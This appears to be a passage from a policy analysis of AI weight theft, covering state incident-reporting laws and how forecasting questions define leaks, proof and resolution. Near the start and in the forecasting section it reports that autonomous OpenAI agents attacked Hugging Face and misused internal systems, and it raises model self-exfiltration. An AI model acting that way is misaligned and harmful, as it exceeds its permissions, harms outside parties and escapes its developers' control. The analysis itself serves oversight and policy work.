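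The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face revived the argument about thresholds in California. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 didn't cover the attack by OpenAI's agents, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. OpenAI itself asked for a stronger law and proposed, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information.

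This would address part of the incentive not to look, but it covers only what models do to other companies, so it wouldn't apply if a spy stole OpenAI's own weights. OpenAI also called for stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around internal controls. That might make self-exfiltration less likely, but it wouldn't require anyone to report a theft by a human.

California's regular review of SB 53 may not fix this. Each year, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not to the definition of "critical safety incident". The annual reports in New York and Illinois, by contrast, must include any recommended changes to each state's Act as a whole. It would be better to require developers to send a short, confidential notice once they reasonably believe that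 an outsider has a usable copy of the weights, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

### Informed regulators and an empty public record

Confidentiality makes it easier for developers to report candidly, and it may keep a thief from learning about an investigation. It also means officials can know about a theft for months while the public has no evidence of it.

In the example, the AI Office should know by day 9 that the developer thinks theft is likely. The public learns only on day 30, when someone posts the files, and might never have found out if the thief had kept them private. The code requires signatories to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where necessary, but they can remove sensitive details, and the requirement doesn't cover incident reports.

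The three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. Officials can share the reports with other parts of government, but the public gets only anonymised totals, and officials must remove anything that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity or trade secrets. Few companies train models of this size, so even a total of one might identify the victim, which gives officials a reason to publish little.

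Developers may stay silent, but all three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a frontier model, or about how the developer manages that risk. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A company could violate this rule if it announced on day 5 that its weights were safe although its investigators thought theft likely. Saying "We don't comment on security matters" would probably be lawful.

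Officials or the public may also learn some information from employees or auditors. Illinois protects employees who manage critical safety risks if they report a substantial danger to the authorities, though their reports are also confidential. From 2028, the state also requires large developers to hire independent auditors and publish the auditors' findings, with redactions. An auditor checking whether a company followed its own plan for securing weights might find evidence of a theft, but the company could redact the details to protect its security.

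A confidential report doesn't make a transfer confirmed in the sense used here, because confirmation depends on what the public knows. California's first summary of critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the summary shows no incidents involving weights, that will be weak evidence that none were stolen, because developers had no duty to tell the state about a theft that caused no injury.

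## How forecasting questions define release and what they can resolve on

People who resolve forecasting questions normally have only public evidence, so a question about a theft that the developer reported in confidence will probably resolve No. Question writers can't change that, but their wording determines which public evidence is enough and how much anyone can learn from a No.

An early example is *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), from the forecasting site Metaculus. It asked whether the weights of OPT-175B, which Meta gave only to researchers who applied, would become public "via a leak or hack" by 2023. The median forecast from 57 participants was 1 per cent, and the question resolved No on 1 January 2023. About two months later, someone posted the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had shared in much the same way, on 4chan. That doesn't make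 1 per cent a bad forecast, but the No was weak evidence that requiring researchers to apply keeps weights private. It was no evidence about undisclosed theft, because the question would also have resolved No if a hacker had copied the weights without publishing them.

### Which weights and which recipient

Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July* asks whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face took "any OpenAI model weights". "Any" would include a small old model or a copy of gpt-oss-120b, which the agents could have downloaded like anyone else. A forecaster thinking only of the unreleased model that led the attack may therefore be answering a narrower question. It is also unclear which agents count as the "swarm". OpenAI's technical report covers the agents' activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure separately from the Hugging Face intrusion, and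 also describes agents misusing an internal software store in May and early July. If weights left during one of these other episodes, someone would have to decide whether the agents responsible belonged to the swarm.

Metaculus' *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier* is broader still. It covers any system from a frontier laboratory whose weights are "stolen or leaked" before 2030, so an obsolete model could count if a leading laboratory made it. The title gives a deadline but no start date. Because LLaMA had already leaked from Meta in 2023, the question needs a start date in its criteria to be worth forecasting.

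Mantic's question about theft by a Russian actor before 2030 specifies in more detail what must be stolen. It runs on Manifold, where people trade shares with play money and the price of a share serves as the probability. The stolen model must have taken more than 10^26 operations to train, and its developer must have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The question's author took both thresholds from California's SB 53. Either a complete set of weights or a checkpoint from at least 70 per cent of the way through training counts.

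Suppose a developer plans to spend 2 × 10^26 operations on a model. A checkpoint at 69 per cent has used 1.38 × 10^26, which is more than a finished model needs to qualify, but it fails the 70 per cent rule. Under a later clause, checkpoints with "frontier capabilities" also count, so this one might qualify, depending on which clause the person resolving the question follows. The developer can also lower a checkpoint's percentage after the theft by extending the planned training run. Extending it by a sixth turns a 70 per cent checkpoint into a 60 per cent one. A percentage is still easier to apply than a phrase like "most of the way through", if someone with access to the training records publishes the figure.

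The only threshold in the title of Metaculus' *Will the estimated training FLOPs of any exfiltrated AI exceed the indicated* is training compute. The question pairs years with amounts, such as "10e26" for 2026. In standard computer notation that means 10^27, but many people would read it as 10^26. A stolen model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would exceed the threshold only under the second reading.

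Manifold's *Will AlphaFold 3 weights be leaked by 2025-01-31?* counts partial, modified or fine-tuned weights if they are enough to reproduce AlphaFold 3's core functions, and it does not use percentages or compute. This criterion is close to the functional test, and it works well for a model that does one measurable job. For a general-purpose chatbot, the question writer would first have to say which functions are the core ones.

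The questions also differ on who must end up with the copy. The OPT-175B and AlphaFold questions require the public to have it. Mantic's criteria require the recipient to be a group with a Russian connection that authoritative sources describe as an advanced threat or capable of complex intrusions. An insider counts if he acted for Russian interests and not purely for personal gain, so an engineer who sells the weights to the Russian government because he needs the money would be hard to classify.

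### Whether the developer agreed

Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023) asks whether a model as capable as the original GPT-4 will be "widely available for download" before 2025. Its title doesn't specify whether the developer must have permitted the download. Metaculus resolved the question Yes on 23 July 2024, the day Meta published Llama 3.1 405B. The model had reportedly leaked the day before, so if the deadline had fallen that night, someone would have had to decide whether a leaked file of more than 700 gigabytes was "widely" available.

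Metaculus' *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4* depends on whether a model counts as open source instead of whether it is available. It also resolved Yes, with 63 forecasters, but someone who applied the Open Source Initiative's definition strictly could not have resolved it Yes based on a Llama model. The two wordings usually lead to the same resolution because most people call any downloadable model open source. They will lead to different resolutions when the person resolving the question uses a stricter definition that the model doesn't meet.

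Manifold's *Will Meta release an open source language model that outperforms GPT-4* required Meta's model to beat GPT-4's average score on three named benchmarks. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta left out the result on one of them, HellaSwag, because the model might have seen the questions in training. The market's creator ignored that benchmark, deemed the model open-source, and resolved the market Yes, also citing the model's high rating on a public leaderboard.

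Llama's missing HellaSwag score could have changed the answer. GPT-4's three scores (0.953, 0.864 and 0.963) total 2.780, and Llama's two reported scores (0.886 and 0.969) total 1.855, so Llama needed more than 0.925 on HellaSwag to have the higher average. Llama probably could have scored that high, but nobody completed the comparison the 22 traders had bet on.

Traders in the AlphaFold market could bet on a leak, on official publication by Google, or on neither. The weights count as officially open once people can download them without manual approval, however restrictive the terms. Anything without *public* official approval counts as a leak, including an unofficial upload that people suspect managers secretly approved.

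A rule that resolves the question on what the company publicly admits would settle the case of an executive who stages a leak to avoid a safety review, without anyone having to read her messages. The result may not match what happened, so the rule suits a forecasting market with a deadline better than it would suit a regulator.

### What counts as proof

Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of* resolves Yes if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses before 2027 that it suffered a cyberattack after the market opened and believes that someone stole the weights of at least one of its proprietary models. Requiring only belief is sensible because the company doesn't have to prove the theft. But only the company's own disclosure counts, so the market would resolve No if the US government indicted the thieves and the victim refused to comment. It would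 also resolve No if the victim were xAI or DeepSeek, and perhaps if an employee carried the files out on a drive, since that might not count as a cyberattack.

Mantic's criteria accept three tiers of source:

- Governments: the victim's own government, the US, the UK, an EU member state or one of the Five Eyes intelligence agencies. Sanctions or an indictment that cite the theft also count.
- Private organisations: an official statement by the victim, or a report by a major cybersecurity firm that a major news outlet corroborates.
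- Journalists: an investigation by a major outlet with several independent sources, technical details and statements on the record.

Whichever tier applies, the source must explicitly name Russian actors, and calling the theft "state-sponsored" is not enough. This keeps resolvers from having to guess who was responsible, but it means that even a well-documented theft may not qualify.

The weakest part of these criteria is the clause under which the victim's explicit denial of the theft, or of its attribution to Russia, "weighs heavily against Yes". Suppose prosecutors indict three Russian officers and the developer denies that it lost any weights. The indictment meets the government tier, but the denial counts towards No, and the clause gives no way to weigh one against the other. A company might deny a theft whether or not it happened, so a bare denial deserves little weight against an indictment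 that describes the evidence. The clause would be better if a denial could block a Yes only when the attribution rests on journalism.

Manifold's AlphaFold 3 question requires at least two of four kinds of evidence: benchmark results that match Google's published ones, working predictions that match the model's known outputs, a technical analysis by established researchers, and confirmation from Google. A takedown notice can count as confirmation, because a company that wants copies removed usually has to claim them as its own.

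Matching AlphaFold 3's benchmark results and matching its predictions are nearly the same proof. A good enough reconstruction trained from scratch, as OpenFold3 was, might pass both without any leak. The market also requires that the weights be AlphaFold 3's, but its listed proofs don't establish this unless one comes from Google or from researchers who have compared the files. Requiring at least one proof of origin would fix this, but resolution would take longer, and a leak that Google ignored might never qualify.

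### Six cases under four wordings

The wording matters most when people use past events to judge how likely the next one is. The table applies four of these wordings to six cases. It leaves out deadlines, lists of named companies, nationality, and thresholds for compute or revenue, which would rule out several cases however the question defines release.

| Case | Public through a leak or hack (OPT-175B) | Stolen or leaked (any frontier laboratory) | Developer discloses a cyberattack and believes weights were stolen | Authoritative source attributes the theft to a sophisticated actor |
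|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No, Meta described people getting round its approval process | No, nobody attributed the leak to such an actor |
| Miqu, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No, a customer's employee leaked it | No, for the same reason |
| Access to Mythos Preview, 2026 | No | No | No | No |
| Distillation of Claude, 2025–26 | No | No | No | No, agencies named the companies but not a theft of weights |
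| OpenAI's model at Los Alamos, 2025 | No | No, OpenAI agreed to it | No | No |
| An intelligence agency's secret theft | No | Yes in fact, but probably No at the deadline | No, unless the developer finds out and says so | No, unless a qualifying source names the thief |

LLaMA and Miqu are the best-known cases of weights getting out, but neither would count under the two wordings about theft. They are therefore much better precedents for the OPT-175B and AlphaFold questions than for a question about a company disclosing a theft.

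The Mythos access and the distillation campaigns come out as No under all four wordings, though both produced headlines about leaks or theft. An automated trader on Manifold explained its bet on No partly by noting that copying a model's behaviour through its API didn't meet the criteria, and that Anthropic had said the Mythos incident involved no stolen weights. The Los Alamos arrangement also comes out as No under all four, but only because each wording excludes permitted transfers in some way. A question on whether OpenAI would "release weights to a third party" might well resolve Yes.

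A secret theft is the only case where a question is likely to resolve differently from what actually happened. It is also the case a security agency would most want forecasters to estimate.

### How much the probabilities are worth

Each of these figures comes from a particular day:

| Event | Probability | People | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B becomes public through a leak or hack by 2023 | 1% | 57 | Final forecast, resolved No on 1 January 2023 |
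| A model as capable as GPT-4 is widely downloadable before 2025 | 99% | 108 | Final forecast, resolved Yes on 23 July 2024 |
| AlphaFold 3 leaks by 31 January 2025 | 75% | 4 | 15 December 2024 |
| AlphaFold 3 leaks by 31 January 2025 | 11% | 6 | 10 January 2025 |
| A frontier laboratory's weights are stolen or leaked before 2030 | 57% | 6 | 28 December 2024 |
| A frontier laboratory's weights are stolen or leaked before 2030 | 68% | 7 | October 2025 |
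| A source attributes a theft to a Russian actor before 2030 | 50% | 3 | 16 December 2025 |
| One of four laboratories discloses a theft before 2027 | 41% | 36 | 9 May 2026 |
| Confirmation that the Hugging Face agents took OpenAI weights | 7% | 14 | 9 September 2026 |

Only the two resolved questions drew more than 50 people, and most of the others had too few for their probabilities to be strong evidence. In the earlier copy of the AlphaFold market on Manifold, four traders put the chance of a leak at 75 per cent. Less than four weeks later, six traders put it at 11 per cent. Some fall was reasonable as the deadline approached, but a drop of 64 points probably had more to do with who was trading than with Google's security. The 50 per cent chance of a Russian theft, from a market with three traders, may be little more than the market's opening probability.

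The Metaculus question on stolen or leaked weights asked people for their own forecast and their prediction of the crowd's median. In December 2024 these stood at 57 and 65 per cent. By October 2025, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, people's own forecasts had risen to 68 per cent, while their prediction of the median was still 65. In a group of seven, one person joining or changing their forecast could account for most of the rise.

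Even 36 traders are not many. The automated trader, which put the chance of a disclosed theft at 18 per cent, moved the price from 43.3 to 39.6 per cent by spending 78 units of play money. Another automated trader had put the chance at about 25 per cent when the price was near 54. Neither estimate was necessarily right, but a policy paper shouldn't present a price that moves this easily as the market's estimate.

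### From a theft to a Yes

A question that needs disclosure will usually have a much lower probability than the theft itself. The gap can be worked out, at least roughly. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that someone steals weights from a group of developers during the period in question. If that happens, she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the victim detects it in time, a 50 per cent chance that a victim who has detected it discloses it, and an 80 per cent chance that the disclosure names weights and doesn't just mention "proprietary information". These numbers are invented. The chance of a Yes is:

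0.30 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.072

That is about 7 per cent, less than a quarter of the chance of a theft.

Now suppose the criteria also accept credible press reports. The analyst expects these to catch 20 per cent of the thefts that no developer discloses, which have a combined probability of 0.30 − 0.072 = 0.228. She also expects a false but credible report in 3 per cent of cases where no theft happened. The chance of a Yes becomes:

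0.072 + (0.20 × 0.228) + (0.03 × 0.70) ≈ 0.139

The looser wording doubles the figure to 13.9 per cent, even though the number of thefts is the same. False reports account for 2.1 of those percentage points, so about 15 per cent of Yes resolutions would be wrong.

A No is less informative than it looks. If the strict question resolves No, the analyst should revise her belief in a theft to:

0.228 ÷ (1 − 0.072) ≈ 0.246

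Her estimate falls from 30 per cent to about 25. A No on the looser question would lower it to 21 per cent, because silence from both developers and journalists is somewhat better evidence than silence from developers alone. Neither result would justify telling a government that the weights are safe.

The same arithmetic can be run backwards to find how many thefts a real price implies. With the analyst's inputs, even a certain theft would have only a 24 per cent chance of producing a qualifying disclosure. Manifold's price of 41 per cent in May 2026 would then require about two certain thefts, each with an independent chance of disclosure, because 1 − 0.76² is 42 per cent. The traders may have expected more thefts than that suggests, since any theft after the market opened about two and a half years earlier would count. They may have thought companies far more likely to detect and disclose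 a theft than the analyst does. Or the price may have been too high, since both automated traders' estimates were lower. Even the 18 per cent estimate would imply a 75 per cent chance of a single theft on her numbers.

### Discoveries and corrections after the deadline

Companies can take months to discover a theft and longer to announce it. The automated trader's closest precedent for a laboratory disclosing an intrusion was the 2023 breach at OpenAI, which affected an internal forum and became public only in 2024.

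If thefts are equally likely on every day of a period of length T, and each takes a time L to become public, the share that becomes public before the deadline is:

(T − L) ÷ T

If thefts come to light six months after they happen, a one-year question would count half of those that eventually become known, and a five-year question would count 90 per cent. Questions with short deadlines therefore miss the largest share of thefts, although people find them the easiest to forecast and the most satisfying to settle.

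Mantic's criteria partly deal with this by counting earlier thefts that a source attributes to Russia while the question is open. But the attribution must still come before 2030. If Russian hackers stole a model in October 2029 and the US government accused them the following March, the question would already have resolved No. The obvious remedy is to set one deadline for the theft and a later one for evidence of it. Forecasters would then wait longer for their scores, and some would lose interest.

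The opposite problem arises when evidence seems sound at the deadline but later proves wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes an example from a real-money market. Kalshi, an American exchange, had said it would settle a market on the Oscars' television audience when a major news source published the figure. *The New York Times* published a number minutes after the ceremony and a higher one the next day. Kalshi kept to the first number because its criteria required publication and didn't mention corrections.

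A Polymarket question on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad used maps from the Institute for the Study of War as its resolution source. Hours before the market was due to resolve, the institute's map changed to show the town as captured, and Polymarket resolved the question Yes. The institute later said the change was unapproved, and the supposed Russian advance disappeared from the map.

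The same thing can happen to a question about weights. Suppose a company announced on 20 December that it believed its weights were stolen, then withdrew the claim in January after finding the missing backup. Under Manifold's rule, it would still have made the disclosure that the criteria require. Waiting 30 days before making a Yes final would catch mistakes that people correct quickly, including all three of these, but not a mistake that takes a year to correct. Reopening old questions would fix those too, but then nobody could ever treat a score or a payout as settled.

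### Annulment and panels of judges

Sometimes a forecasting question has no defensible answer. *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) asks the same question about several years. The 2024 version resolved No and the 2025 version Yes, but the platform annulled the 2026 version, so nobody could earn or lose points on it. That version had 126 forecasters, which suggests that even popular questions can be annulled. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the historical share of annulled questions on Metaculus at about 8 per cent.

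Annulment can distort a forecast about theft, even though it treats all forecasters alike. Imagine 100 equally likely futures. In 7 a developer confirms a theft, in 10 there is a disputed report, and in 83 nothing is reported. If the platform annuls the question in the disputed cases, the best-scoring forecast is 7 out of 93, or about 7.5 per cent. If 8 of the 10 disputed reports were true, the real chance of a theft would be at least 15 per cent, so readers who took the forecast as the chance of a theft would see only about half the real figure.

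Under Mantic's criteria, the question resolves as ambiguous if too little is known about how much compute was used to train the stolen model. Leading developers often don't disclose that figure, so a proven theft could still resolve as ambiguous.

A platform can also have people judge disputed questions instead of annulling them. At Kalshi, an employee decides whether the criteria have been met. Polymarket leaves disputes to holders of a cryptocurrency, who vote on the answer and lose some of their holdings if they vote with the minority. This penalty is meant to make voters converge on the truth, but in practice each voter has to guess what the others will do. When traders tried to force a Yes on whether Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, a Polymarket employee recommended No with two minutes left to vote, then switched to Yes because the vote was already going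 that way. Yes won with 99 per cent of the vote, though Astral Codex Ten regards that answer as wrong.

Bosse and colleagues used a panel of AI agents to resolve 1,499 questions. Three were copies of an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro, and a fourth, based on Claude Opus 4.5, broke ties or overruled the others on 131 questions where they disagreed. An experienced forecaster checked 100 of the results and found four errors. Two questions had the wrong answer, and two should have been annulled.

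These results are more encouraging for ordinary questions than for theft. The researchers found that one of the hardest tasks was establishing that an event had not happened if it would not have been widely reported, and a secret theft is such an event. The agents also missed some of the same things. The two copies with identical instructions disagreed 70 times, while each disagreed with the copy given different instructions at least 100 times.

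Shared blind spots matter because they remove most of the benefit of having several judges. If three judges are each right 90 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right in:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

or about 97 per cent of cases. If all three rely on the same misleading news story, the figure stays at 90 per cent. A panel on weight theft should therefore include people who would look at different things, such as an investigator of network intrusions, somebody who can test model files, and a reporter or former official who knows how governments make attributions.

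### A model wording in three questions

Much of the trouble comes from asking one question about three different things: whether a transfer happened, whether anyone has confirmed it, and whether the public can get the weights. A question writer can ask about each separately, using one shared definition. For a developer called X and the year 2027, the definition could read:

> "X's weights" means the learned numbers of any model that X trained with more than 10^26 operations and has not already published, or numbers derived from them by copying, rounding or further training. The holder must be able to run the resulting model on hardware they choose and reach at least 90 per cent of the original's score on a test named here. Access through an app or API does not count, nor does a model trained only on X's outputs.

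The three questions would then be:

- Occurrence: did anyone obtain X's weights without X's permission during 2027? On 31 December 2029, three judges named in advance each give a probability, based on all the public evidence by then. The question resolves to the middle one of the three.
- Confirmation: by 31 December 2028, will there be public confirmation of such a transfer? An acknowledgement by X or the recipient counts, as does a formal government finding that names X's weights, or tests on the copy that an independent laboratory has repeated. Press reports alone do not. A Yes becomes final after 30 days unless the source withdraws its finding. A denial by X does not reverse it.
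- Public availability: at any time in 2027, UTC, will members of the public be able to download X's weights for at least six hours in total, from any source, with or without X's permission? A download that needs an employee's approval does not count.

If X published the weights in the ordinary way, the occurrence question would resolve to a probability near zero, the confirmation question to No and the public availability question to Yes. Leaving aside its size, LLaMA would have resolved to a high probability on occurrence and Yes on the other two. A secret theft would resolve to No on confirmation and public availability, and to whatever probability the judges thought right on occurrence. Sharing the weights with Los Alamos would not count towards any of the three questions. The six-hour minimum would include a model like WizardLM-2, which was online for about a day, but exclude a page that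 an engineer fixed within minutes, unless copies kept circulating.

If the question of whether a theft occurred resolves to a probability, the scoring has to change slightly. The penalty becomes (p − q)², where p is the forecast and q is the judges' median probability. A forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by forecasting the average value she expects q to take. If the judges' probabilities are accurate on average, that value is also the chance that a theft took place, so she has no reason to shift her forecast towards what will be provable.

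The need for judges is the main drawback. Somebody has to pay them, and if two years pass with no report of a theft, their answers will depend largely on what they believed at the start. A judge who shared the analyst's 30 per cent starting point and her views on disclosure would still say about 25 per cent. One who started at 5 per cent would say about 4 per cent. Forecasters would then be predicting the judges' starting beliefs as much as whether a theft occurred, and the question writer could limit this only by publishing the judges' starting probabilities when the question opens.

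Three questions would also divide an already small crowd, and seven people spread over them would produce forecasts of little use. The 90 per cent test will sometimes be impossible to run, for instance when a government confirms a theft but nobody outside has the files. The judges or the platform would then have to presume that a complete copy works. A platform that can't find judges, or can't wait until the end of 2029, could run only the questions on confirmation and public availability, but its readers would then have to estimate the chance of an undiscovered theft themselves.
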